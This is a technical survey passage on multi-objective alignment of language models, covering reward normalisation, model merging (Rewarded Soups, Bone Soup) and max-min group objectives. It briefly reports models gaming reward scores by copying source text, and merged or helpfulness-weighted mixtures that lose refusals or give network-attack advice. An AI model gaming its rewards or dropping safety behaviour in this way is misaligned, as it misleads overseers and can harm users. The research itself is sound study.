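In a weighted sum of raw scores, the weights set how many points of one score offset a point of another. When each score is normalised separately, the weights set this trade-off in standard deviations within a group instead. Suppose that, for one prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and costs have a standard deviation of 5. Equal weights then treat one point of helpfulness as worth five points of cost, which is equivalent to multiplying the raw cost by 0.2. For another prompt, where both standard deviations are 1, the same weights are equivalent to multiplying the raw cost by 1.

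Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for constraints in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If GRPO normalises the combined score r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost, raising λ also raises the standard deviation it divides by. Suppose r has a standard deviation of 1, c has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Raising λ from 1 to 10 then increases the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in c on the normalised score from 0.10 to 0.71, but it also reduces the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in r from 0.995 to 0.71.

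Within a group, this division preserves the balance between reward and cost, since both have the same denominator. But it distorts the reward signal across groups. A higher λ shrinks the signal on prompts where the cost varies and leaves it unchanged on prompts where the cost is constant, so the constant-cost prompts gain influence over what the model learns about the reward.

Normalising each part first removes this side effect. In tests on a gridworld, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning, Girgis and colleagues' version satisfied its limits more reliably and did as well or better on the main task. It assigns a cost of 1 to a violation and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of cases. This is easier to interpret than a learned cost of −3.

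They acknowledge that the result no longer maximises the original Lagrangian exactly. For example, a multiplier computed in advance from the dual function would have the wrong scale. An adaptive multiplier can correct for this because it responds to the measured constraint violation, but a fixed one has to be retuned.

Most of these experiments use rewards that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about learned preference scores. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained seven models on human ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO did and improved emotional awareness about three times as much. The two methods used the ratings in different formats, so normalisation may explain only part of the gap.

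### Which objectives need an adjustable weight?

Adjustable weights are useful only when objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can predict these conflicts before training in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026). They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities and trained MODPO models at five or six weights for each pair. Verbosity appears twice, once with longer responses as the goal and once with shorter ones.

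They tested two predictors. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs in which the two objectives favour different responses. The second, the correlation, measures whether the reference model's more helpful responses also score higher on the other quality. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored responses to 400 prompts.

| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights that improved both |
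|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer responses | HelpSteer | 23% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter responses | HelpSteer | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction following | UltraFeedback | 16% | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19% | 0.81 | None |

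The predictors worked well for HelpSteer, where people scored the responses, but failed for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of this failure to long, repetitive text. Some UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per response, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a four-word sequence.

When the researchers generated the responses again with a penalty on repetition, the UltraFeedback models' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On average, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following all improved at every weight, although honesty gained less than 0.02. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574.

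The penalty changed HelpSteer's scores much less, but enough to alter the conclusion for two pairs. Complexity and longer responses now also improved together with helpfulness at every weight, despite their low correlations with it. Shorter responses still traded off against helpfulness. The conflict rate therefore looks like the better predictor, since it was above one half only for shorter responses, and among the other seven settings only truthfulness still declined. Eight settings with one training run per weight are too few to set a reliable threshold, and Tsoi and Dönmez caution that an independent judge would have to confirm the UltraFeedback result.

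Their other experiment paired helpfulness with harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF data, and the weights predicted the outcome only loosely. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0 to 0.1 increased the average cost from −2.4 to 2.5, so a developer with a cost limit of zero would have to search for a weight between those two values. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 made both scores worse, lowering the reward from 4.5 to 3.5 and increasing the cost from 9.9 to 10.6. Both scores also worsened between 0.8 and 0.9. Different random seeds might remove these setbacks, but a developer who trains one model per weight would face the same risk.

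### Multiplying the probabilities of finished models

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid further training by combining models that each learned a single objective. Their method, mixing preference optimization, raises each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them:

π(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^ω₁ · π_2(y|x)^ω₂ · …, with weights that add up to one.

Each ideal single-objective policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β), so the product is proportional to π_ref · exp((ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂ + …)/β). This is the exact solution for the weighted sum if all the models used the same reference model and β. In the three-response example, combining the policies for weights 1 and 0 reproduces every row between them.

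For real text, a system can multiply the models' next-token probabilities and rescale them at each step, but this is an approximation, as is LARA's token-level guidance. The system also has to keep every model in memory and run all of them for each token.

Wang and colleagues combined helpful, harmless and humorous versions of Qwen2.5-7B by multiplying their probabilities. An algorithm chose the weights to protect the objective that was doing worst, as a later section explains. At β = 0.5, GPT judges preferred the combined model to the starting model in 54.9% of comparisons for helpfulness, 53.1% for harmlessness and 57.1% for humour, excluding ties. Averaging the three models' parameters with equal weights gave 51.9%, 53.7% and 50.0%. Because the weights also differed, these results don't isolate the benefit of multiplying probabilities. At β = 0.1, the combined model won only 46.3% of the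 helpfulness comparisons, although the helpful model alone won 53.5%.

### Gains that judges do not see

The run at β = 0.1 also shows that an error in one reward model can nearly remove an objective from the mix. The algorithm gave the humorous model a weight of almost zero because the harmless model already scored high on the humour reward model. But GPT judges found the harmless model funnier than the starting model in only 46.3% of comparisons.

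Zhou and colleagues saw another way for scores to rise without better answers. When they put heavy weight on factuality or completeness, some models learned to copy passages from the source text. Copying scores well because it avoids factual errors and omissions, but it may not answer the question.

People might catch such problems, but the evaluations of MODPO and MPO used reward models and GPT judges. Human ratings have problems too. When Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people rate responses to prompts about gender, raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases. Participants also rated 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware as toxic and 34% as stereotypically biased. Raising the weight on emotional awareness alone could therefore reward some answers that the same people consider harmful.

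## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

Multiplying the probabilities of finished models, as MPO does, requires running every model for every token. Averaging their parameters instead gives a single network that costs no more to run than one of the originals. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, apply this idea to preference training in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model for each reward.
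2. Average the copies parameter by parameter, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N, where the mixing weights w are non-negative and add up to one.
3. Choose the mixing weights for a given user, either by copying the user's weights on the rewards or by scoring several averages on validation prompts.

Parameter averaging takes one training run per reward, however many weightings users ask for. With four rewards, it takes four runs, while training a separate model for each weighting on a grid with steps of 0.2 takes 56.

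### Two working hypotheses

The method relies on two hypotheses that Rame and colleagues support mainly with experiments. The first is that an averaged model scores at least the average of the original models' scores, on every reward:

r_k(w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N) ≥ w₁r_k(θ₁) + … + w_N r_k(θ_N).

The first hypothesis is that averaging two models' parameters produces a model that scores at least as high as the average of their scores. If one model scores 3 on helpfulness and the other scores 1, the model with equally averaged parameters should score at least 2. This is a version of linear mode connectivity, where performance does not deteriorate along the straight line between two models' parameters. The second hypothesis is that the averaged models trace the Pareto front.

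Averaging the parameters of two models may not average their behavior, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives identical outputs with the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the average of those settings, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting model are less likely to have this problem. If training moves one copy from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) and another to (1, 1.1), both multiply the input by 1.1, and their average, (1.05, 1.05), multiplies it by 1.1025.

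The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for this kind of connectivity. Rame and colleagues show that when two models have similar parameters, averaging those parameters gives nearly the same output as averaging the models' predictions. The difference between the two outputs grows with the square of the distance between the models' parameters.

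### When the rewards are quadratic

A smooth reward is roughly quadratic near its maximum. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the two rewards are −θ² and −4(θ − 1)². Training on the first reward gives θ = 0, and training on the second gives θ = 1.

| Weight on the second model | First reward | Second reward | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
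| 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first hypothesis holds. At a mixing weight of 0.5, the averaged model scores higher on both rewards than the average of the two models' scores, which is −0.5 on one reward and −2 on the other. The second hypothesis also holds, because any θ outside the range from 0 to 1 is worse on both rewards than one of the endpoints.

But the best mixing weight differs from the user's weight on the rewards. For someone who values both rewards equally, the best weight on the second model is 0.8, because the second reward is four times as sensitive to θ. Mixing with the user's weight of 0.5 gives a worse score than using the second model alone.

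With more than one parameter, the best model may not be an average of the separately trained models. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the rewards −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², for which separate training gives (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal weights on the rewards, the best model is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6. The equal average of the two models, (2, 0), scores −3.5. The best average puts 71% of the weight on the second model and scores −2.86. Most of the equal average's shortfall therefore comes from the choice of mixing weight, which validation can correct. No single mixing weight can remove the rest, because matching the best x requires a weight of 0.5 on the second model and matching the best y requires 0.8.

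Rame and colleagues bound this unavoidable loss for two quadratic rewards to which each parameter contributes separately. Suppose each model scores one point higher than the other on the reward it was trained on, and the user weights the rewards equally. The best average then loses at most 0.03 points if the two rewards' sensitivities to each parameter differ by at most a factor of two, and at most 0.17 points if they differ by at most a factor of ten.

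### Rewarded Soups on LLaMA-7B

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instructions, then used PPO to train low-rank adapters, small added matrices that leave the original parameters unchanged. In two summarization tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists' results, as the first hypothesis predicts.

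To compare the fronts, the team measured hypervolume as the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With only two training runs for each task, averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries, about 8% worse than weighted training's 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, it scored 1.176, about 1% better than weighted training's 1.186.

The mixtures' summaries also change gradually. For a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness model's summary includes suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The factuality model's summary includes only the panic and death caused by the violence. Summaries from the models in between lose the extra details a few at a time and remain fluent.

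These were easy conditions for averaging. Responses in training were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and the test scores came from the same reward models used in training. Another experiment averaged four assistant models, but all four reward models measured whether an answer was adequate, so the rewards probably conflicted little.

### Personalized soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested preferences that differ more. A response could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be brief or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. The team trained a version of Tulu-7B for each of these six preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as the preference data. For a user who wants a thorough, friendly answer that a schoolchild could understand, the method averages the parameters of the three matching models.

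The main alternative, prompted training, puts all three preferences in the prompt and uses PPO to train a single model on all eight combinations. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the methods on 50 prompts. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, no preferences stated | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary preference training | 43.6% | 46.7% |
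| Tulu-7B, preferences stated in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitation of preferred responses | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

In direct comparisons of the top two methods, GPT-4 preferred the averaged models 53.0% of the time, while the crowdworkers preferred prompted training 56.2% of the time. The human result is more reliable because GPT-4 also supplied the training labels.

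Jang and colleagues then added a sassy and a sarcastic style, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. Averaging required training only two new models, whereas prompted training had to start over. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 59.1% of these comparisons. Crowdworkers, who had reached the opposite verdict from GPT-4 in the earlier evaluation, did not judge them.

Ten pairs of opposing preferences would produce 1,024 combinations, but averaging would require training only 20 models. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of averaging, because prompted training produces one model and might learn from a sample of the combinations. The experiments also don't average models trained on opposing preferences, such as the schoolchild and PhD models, so they show only that non-conflicting preferences can be combined.

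### Opposed rewards and Bone Soup

Rame and colleagues found a conflict between rewards that averaging handled badly. They trained an image generator using two measures of beauty and a detector of unsafe images as rewards. The detector's safety score was inversely related to image quality, because it flagged poor images less often. A model trained on a weighted combination of all three rewards scored higher than one made by averaging the parameters of three models, each trained on a single reward.

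Rame and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully opposed, because the specialist models move further apart and may no longer be linearly connected. They suggest training on the combined rewards first and specialising from there. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging very different specialists can produce a model that does poorly on every objective.

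Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soup, instead trains every model on a mixture of the rewards. With two objectives, one model might get 60% of its reward from the first and 40% from the second, and the other model the reverse. In their two-parameter example, the equal average of these models is about (2, −0.58), which scores within 0.001 of the optimum, compared with a loss of 0.9 for the average of the specialists. P-SACPO, described earlier, also benefits from merging models that share an objective.

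The drawback is worse performance for users with extreme preferences. Someone who cares only about the first reward needs three times the first model's parameters minus twice the second's, which gives about (1, 0.06). This scores −0.87 on that reward, while a specialist scores 0. Training on less evenly mixed rewards reduces this problem. Xie and colleagues choose between shares of 60%, 70% and 80% by running the first fifth of training with each.

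Their comparisons use the usual form of hypervolume, in which higher is better:

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 |

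The first three rows use LLaMA-2-7B, and the others use the smaller T5-large. Bone Soup did better in every row, but it also moves the merged model further from its starting point, by an amount chosen on validation data. Some of the improvement may come from this extra step.

In a test with three objectives, weighted training dominated Rewarded Soups, and Bone Soup dominated weighted training. *Merge and Guide* (2025) builds on this approach and adds guidance while the model generates text.

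### Different prompts need different mixtures

The best mixture can vary by prompt, since a harmless question leaves room for more helpfulness and a risky one calls for more caution. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) estimated the loss from using one mixture for all prompts by trying many mixtures on each prompt and keeping the one with the best weighted score. Compared with using the user's weights directly as the mixture, this raised the score by up to 13.1% on a helpfulness and safety task and up to 24.7% on summaries.

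These figures exaggerate the benefit of adapting to the prompt, because generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one raises the score regardless of which mixtures produced them. Picking the best mixture for each prompt gained 6.4% even when the user cared only about helpfulness, for which the helpfulness specialist should be close to the best choice.

Kong and colleagues' method keeps the specialists' adapters separate and uses a small gating network to set the mixing weights at each layer, based on the text so far. An evolutionary search produces a set of gating networks with different trade-offs, and the system selects one to match the user's weighting of the objectives. On the helpfulness and safety task, the method matched the Pareto front obtained by training a separate model for every weighting.

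On an assistant task with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, weighted training still covered more of the front. Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed specialists, which limit what any mixture can do. The method used 20 gating networks for two objectives and 40 for three, so more objectives would need a larger set. Unlike a plain average, it also has to keep all the adapters loaded.

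### More specialists and longer training

Averaging can lose quality even when the objectives don't conflict. Suppose each of N rewards depends on its own parameter and equals −(θ_k − 1)², and every parameter starts at 0. Training a specialist on one reward moves that reward's parameter to 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the equal average sets every parameter to 1/N. Each reward rises from −1 to −0.25 with two specialists, but only to −0.64 with five and −0.81 with ten. Weighted training would raise every reward to 0. This example satisfies the first hypothesis but badly violates the second.

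Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, saw something like this dilution in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to specialize in five areas: mathematics, code, instruction following, languages and safety. They saved checkpoints up to five times past the step with the lowest validation loss, then merged the five specialists. The table shows how often the merged 4-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests from HarmBench.

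| Merging method | Best validation step | Three times as long | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Scaled sum of the changes | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |

The plain average gives the safety specialist's changes a weight of one fifth, while the scaled sum can give them more. TIES keeps more of the refusal behaviour by removing small changes and resolving conflicts where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions. The test contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether these methods also increase over-refusal.

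Long training also made plain averages less accurate. They did best when the specialists stopped training before reaching their lowest validation loss, and had lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the end of training. Yet the loss along the line between two specialists never rose more than 0.35 above the average of the two specialists' losses. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the specialists stayed connected and that interference between their parameter changes made the plain average less accurate.

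Rame and colleagues found no such problem when they doubled the training length on news summaries. The KL penalty in their PPO runs may have kept the models close, whereas Kozodoi's team trained on examples at a constant learning rate. Doubling the training length is also a milder test than training to five times the best step.

### When a shared start is not enough

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) averaged a fine-tuned reward model with the model it had started from. Despite this close connection, the averages scored below the straight line between the two models' scores on visual understanding, especially when the fine-tuned model had a small weight. A shared starting point therefore makes the first hypothesis more plausible but does not guarantee it.

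The training algorithm may also affect how well averaging works. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between versions of a reasoning model trained with different methods and measured the loss of the resulting models on correct answers to school mathematics problems. The loss, which is higher when the correct answers get less probability, changed smoothly between an offline version of GRPO and another method, RIFT. Between RIFT and DPO, it rose sharply past the midpoint, with reported values of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

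The paper's evidence for calling this a barrier is weak. The test checks for the answer immediately after the question, but the DPO model normally writes a long chain of reasoning first, so it scores badly even without averaging. The reported values also rise steadily, while a barrier would normally be a peak between two better models. A better test would let each mixture reason and then check its final answer.

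### Averaging and limits on harm

If the first hypothesis always held, it would limit average harm. In the earlier three-response example, the policy trained only for helpfulness has an average cost of 2.46, and the one trained only for harmlessness has an average cost of −2.76. Averaging their parameters with at least 47% of the weight on the harmless model would then give an average cost of zero or less. But the hypothesis can fail, so real models have no such guarantee, and even a valid guarantee would cover only the average cost.

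Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the parameters of neighbouring MODPO models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, usually at weights 0.2 apart, and compared each merged model with one trained directly at the weight in between. The average cost differed by 1.18 points and the average reward by 1.11. Using the nearest trained model instead of merging gave differences of 2.32 in cost and 1.06 in reward. Each directly trained model came from a single run, so some of the gap may be noise between runs. Even so, a developer who expects an average cost of −1 can't assume that the merged model meets a limit of zero.

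Each mixture therefore needs its own test, and testing many of them raises the chance of wrongly passing one. Suppose a developer uses a test like HC-RLHF's, with a 10% chance of passing a model that exceeds its budget. If 21 mixtures all slightly exceed the budget and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 89%. Limiting each test's error rate to about 0.5% keeps the total risk below 10%, but requires more test responses or a wider safety margin.

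Another risk is that users who can choose the weights may choose an unsafe mixture. When asked how to hack a computer network, Kong and colleagues' system gave advice on attacks when all the weight was on helpfulness, but refused when helpfulness and safety had equal weights. A developer can restrict users to mixtures that have passed a safety test, but anyone who has the separate models can create a less safe mixture without further training.

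## Protecting the worst-off group: max-min objectives

Personalisation avoids conflicts between users by giving each one a different model. A developer who serves everyone with one model has to decide how much each group's preferences count. Ordinary preference training by default weights each group by its share of the comparisons. A max-min objective instead trains the model for whichever group currently scores lowest.

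### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose 80% of annotators are in group one and choose response A over response B 90% of the time. The other 20% are in group two and choose A 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces this weighted average, so it gives A a lead of about 1.05 points. A reward model trained only on group one would give A a lead of 2.2 points, and one trained only on group two would give B the same lead.

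With three or more responses, a single Bradley-Terry model usually can't reproduce all of these averages at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an unrestricted reward model then ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. A response that nearly everyone finds acceptable can therefore outrank a narrow majority's favourite. Each group's influence still depends on its share of the pooled data.

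Some developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote, which turns the 74% into 100% if enough people judge the pair. In the gender-related ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

### How badly the pooled model fits a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters φ* and the parameters φ_u that fit group u:

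‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u)/(4D).

Here η_u is the group's share of the data, D is the maximum length of the feature vectors that describe responses, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. The numerator is then 0.64 for group two and 0.16 for group one. These equal the pooled model's errors in predicting each group's choices, since it predicts 74% for both groups and the actual probabilities are 10% for group two and 90% for group one.

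The proof assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in fixed features, and pooled choices that exactly follow a Bradley-Terry model. With more than two groups, it also requires some group j that differs more from u than from any other group. The "minority" in the proof is therefore the group with the most unusual preferences, which need not be small. The bound can also be loose. For example, if a single feature equals 1 for A and −1 for B, the true distance for group two is 1.62 and the bound is 0.16.

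A second theorem bounds how far a language model trained on the pooled reward falls short of one trained for group u alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training on a single reward. But any single model will usually serve each group less well than a model trained for that group alone. This also applies to their own max-min method, which changes which group bears the loss.

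### Finding the groups and training for the lowest score

MaxMin-RLHF first learns one reward model per group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, it uses a form of expectation-maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models, and the algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
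2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned annotators.

This requires several comparisons from each person. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 70% and another gives 40%. A single choice is 1.75 times as likely under the first model, which is weak evidence, but ten choices together are about 270 times as likely.

The language model is then trained to maximise

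min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's average score under the current model, picks the group with the lowest, and makes a PPO update on that group's reward.

### Experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews. The majority (80% of the data) preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled data produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the groups' preferences didn't conflict. The experiment therefore shows that max-min training can recover a neglected preference, but not how it balances the groups when satisfying one makes the other worse off.

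The second experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposed preferences from *Personalized Soups*, such as for friendly or unfriendly answers. With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between two groups, expectation-maximization assigned all of them to the correct group after four iterations on each of three datasets.

With an even split between the two groups, a single reward model ordered 66.8% of one group's test pairs correctly and 70.4% of the other's, so the groups can't always have disagreed about the same pairs. At a ratio of 10 to 1, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority but 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

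The next table gives the trained models' win rates against Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4. The first number in each cell is for the group that was the majority in the uneven splits.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
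| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The max-min models appear to have been trained on evenly split groups, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Five of the six gains over that row are between 0.8 and 2.9 points, and each of the 50 test prompts is worth two points. Only the 8-point gain on the first dataset is much larger than that. The second numbers fall steeply further down the table. This is evidence that pooling harms a minority, but it is weaker evidence that max-min training repairs the harm, because the table doesn't show MaxMin-RLHF on uneven data.

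### Who is worst off depends on the score scale

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and group one is again 80% of people.

| Response | Group one's score | Group two's score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without a KL penalty, maximising the weighted average always gives A. The max-min policy gives A and B half the time each, so both groups expect 0.5. It never gives C, the only response that both groups score above zero, because the objective compares expected scores and 0.5 is more than 0.4. Taking the minimum group score for each response before averaging would select C. MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts as well as responses, so a group's high scores on some prompts can offset its low scores on others, just as low costs can offset high ones under an average-cost constraint.

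Multiplying group two's scores by ten leaves B as its favourite, but the max-min policy then chooses B only 1/11 of the time, because that is enough to make the two groups' expected scores equal. Dividing group two's original scores by ten instead raises B's share to 10/11.

Comparisons can't determine which of these scales is right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap in scores means that people choose consistently, which may be because they care a lot, the difference is obvious, or they had good instructions. A group that clicks carelessly gets flat scores, so it looks badly off and can gain influence.

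The max-min policy also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each group's scores. If all of group two's scores are 1 lower, the policy always gives B. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) states that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over responses. This can't be true for all possible scores, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

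A developer can normalize each group's scores to have the same mean and standard deviation under the reference model. This removes the arbitrary units, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake.

### Max-min as a constrained problem

The max-min objective is equivalent to maximising t − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where t is a floor that every group's average score must reach. With a multiplier λ_g for each group, the Lagrangian is

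t · (1 − Σ λ_g) + Σ λ_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Since t can be any number, the first term could grow without limit unless the multipliers add up to one. That leaves a weighted sum of the groups' scores, with weights that have to be found during training. Unlike a harm limit, the floor can always be met, because t can be lowered until every group reaches it.

In the example with group two's scores multiplied by ten, the weights are 10/11 for group one and 1/11 for group two. A and B then have the same weighted score, so without a KL penalty the weights don't determine how to mix them. MaxMin-RLHF puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring group at each update, so training can swing between A and B. The KL penalty and small steps should reduce the swings, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't prove that the algorithm converges.

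The same objective can protect the lowest score across several reward models instead of across several groups. Mixing preference optimization, described earlier, chooses its weights this way. When a score is well above the floor, its multiplier is zero, which is why that method gave its humorous model almost no weight. Differences in scale matter even more here, because separate reward models score humour and harmlessness.

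### Group-robust preference optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) applies the max-min idea to DPO by minimising the largest of the groups' DPO losses. The method requires a group label for each comparison and adds a description of the group to the prompt.

The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group, with the weights adding up to one. At each step, it draws a comparison from the pooled data and updates the weight of the group it came from:

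α_g ← α_g · exp(step size · (N/N_g) · loss).

The algorithm rescales the group weights to add up to one, then updates the language model on the current comparison with its gradient multiplied by α_g · N/N_g, where α_g is the weight of group g, N is the total number of comparisons, and N_g is the number from group g. Groups whose losses stay high gain weight steadily. If one group's loss remains 0.4 above another's and the step size is 0.01, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows about sevenfold over 500 updates.

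The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups appearing rarely, but it makes their updates erratic. With the same step size, one comparison with a loss of 0.69 from a group with 1% of the data doubles that group's weight relative to the others.

Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence for certain losses when training changes only the model's final layer. They report that, on global opinion data, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups, narrowed the gaps in loss between groups, and predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary training.

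Because the prompt names the group, the model can give each group a different answer. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the model learns each group's preferences equally well, which is easier than choosing one answer for people who disagree.

### A high loss is different from a bad outcome

A group can have a high DPO loss because the model serves it badly or because its members disagree. Suppose that members of one group make the same choice on each pair 95% of the time, and members of another do so only 60% of the time. Even a model that predicts these probabilities perfectly has a loss of 0.20 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. Both losses start at 0.69, so training can hardly reduce the second.

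The second group's loss can't fall below 0.67, but its weight keeps growing, so the first group gets less and less of the training. The max-min objective has the same value whether the first group's loss is 0.20 or 0.67, even though at 0.67 the model predicts that group's choices barely better than a coin flip. Subtracting an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss would help, but estimating it requires several judgments of the same pair.

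Members of the same demographic group do disagree this much. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The values ranged from 0.33 for conservative participants to 0.44 for Black participants. Groups also differed from each other, with men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did. But serving a group's average member well can still leave many others in the group badly served.

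### Small groups and unknown membership

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by varying the minority's share of the comparisons. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns shared features from everyone's data and only a few weights per group. In the film review task, both groups wanted short reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, both wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred step-by-step teaching. The table gives the minority's average score.

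| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

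Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. Their scores were also lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that chance in training played a part. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the groups a shared preference, which suits their method, but the method still did much worse than using the true scores.

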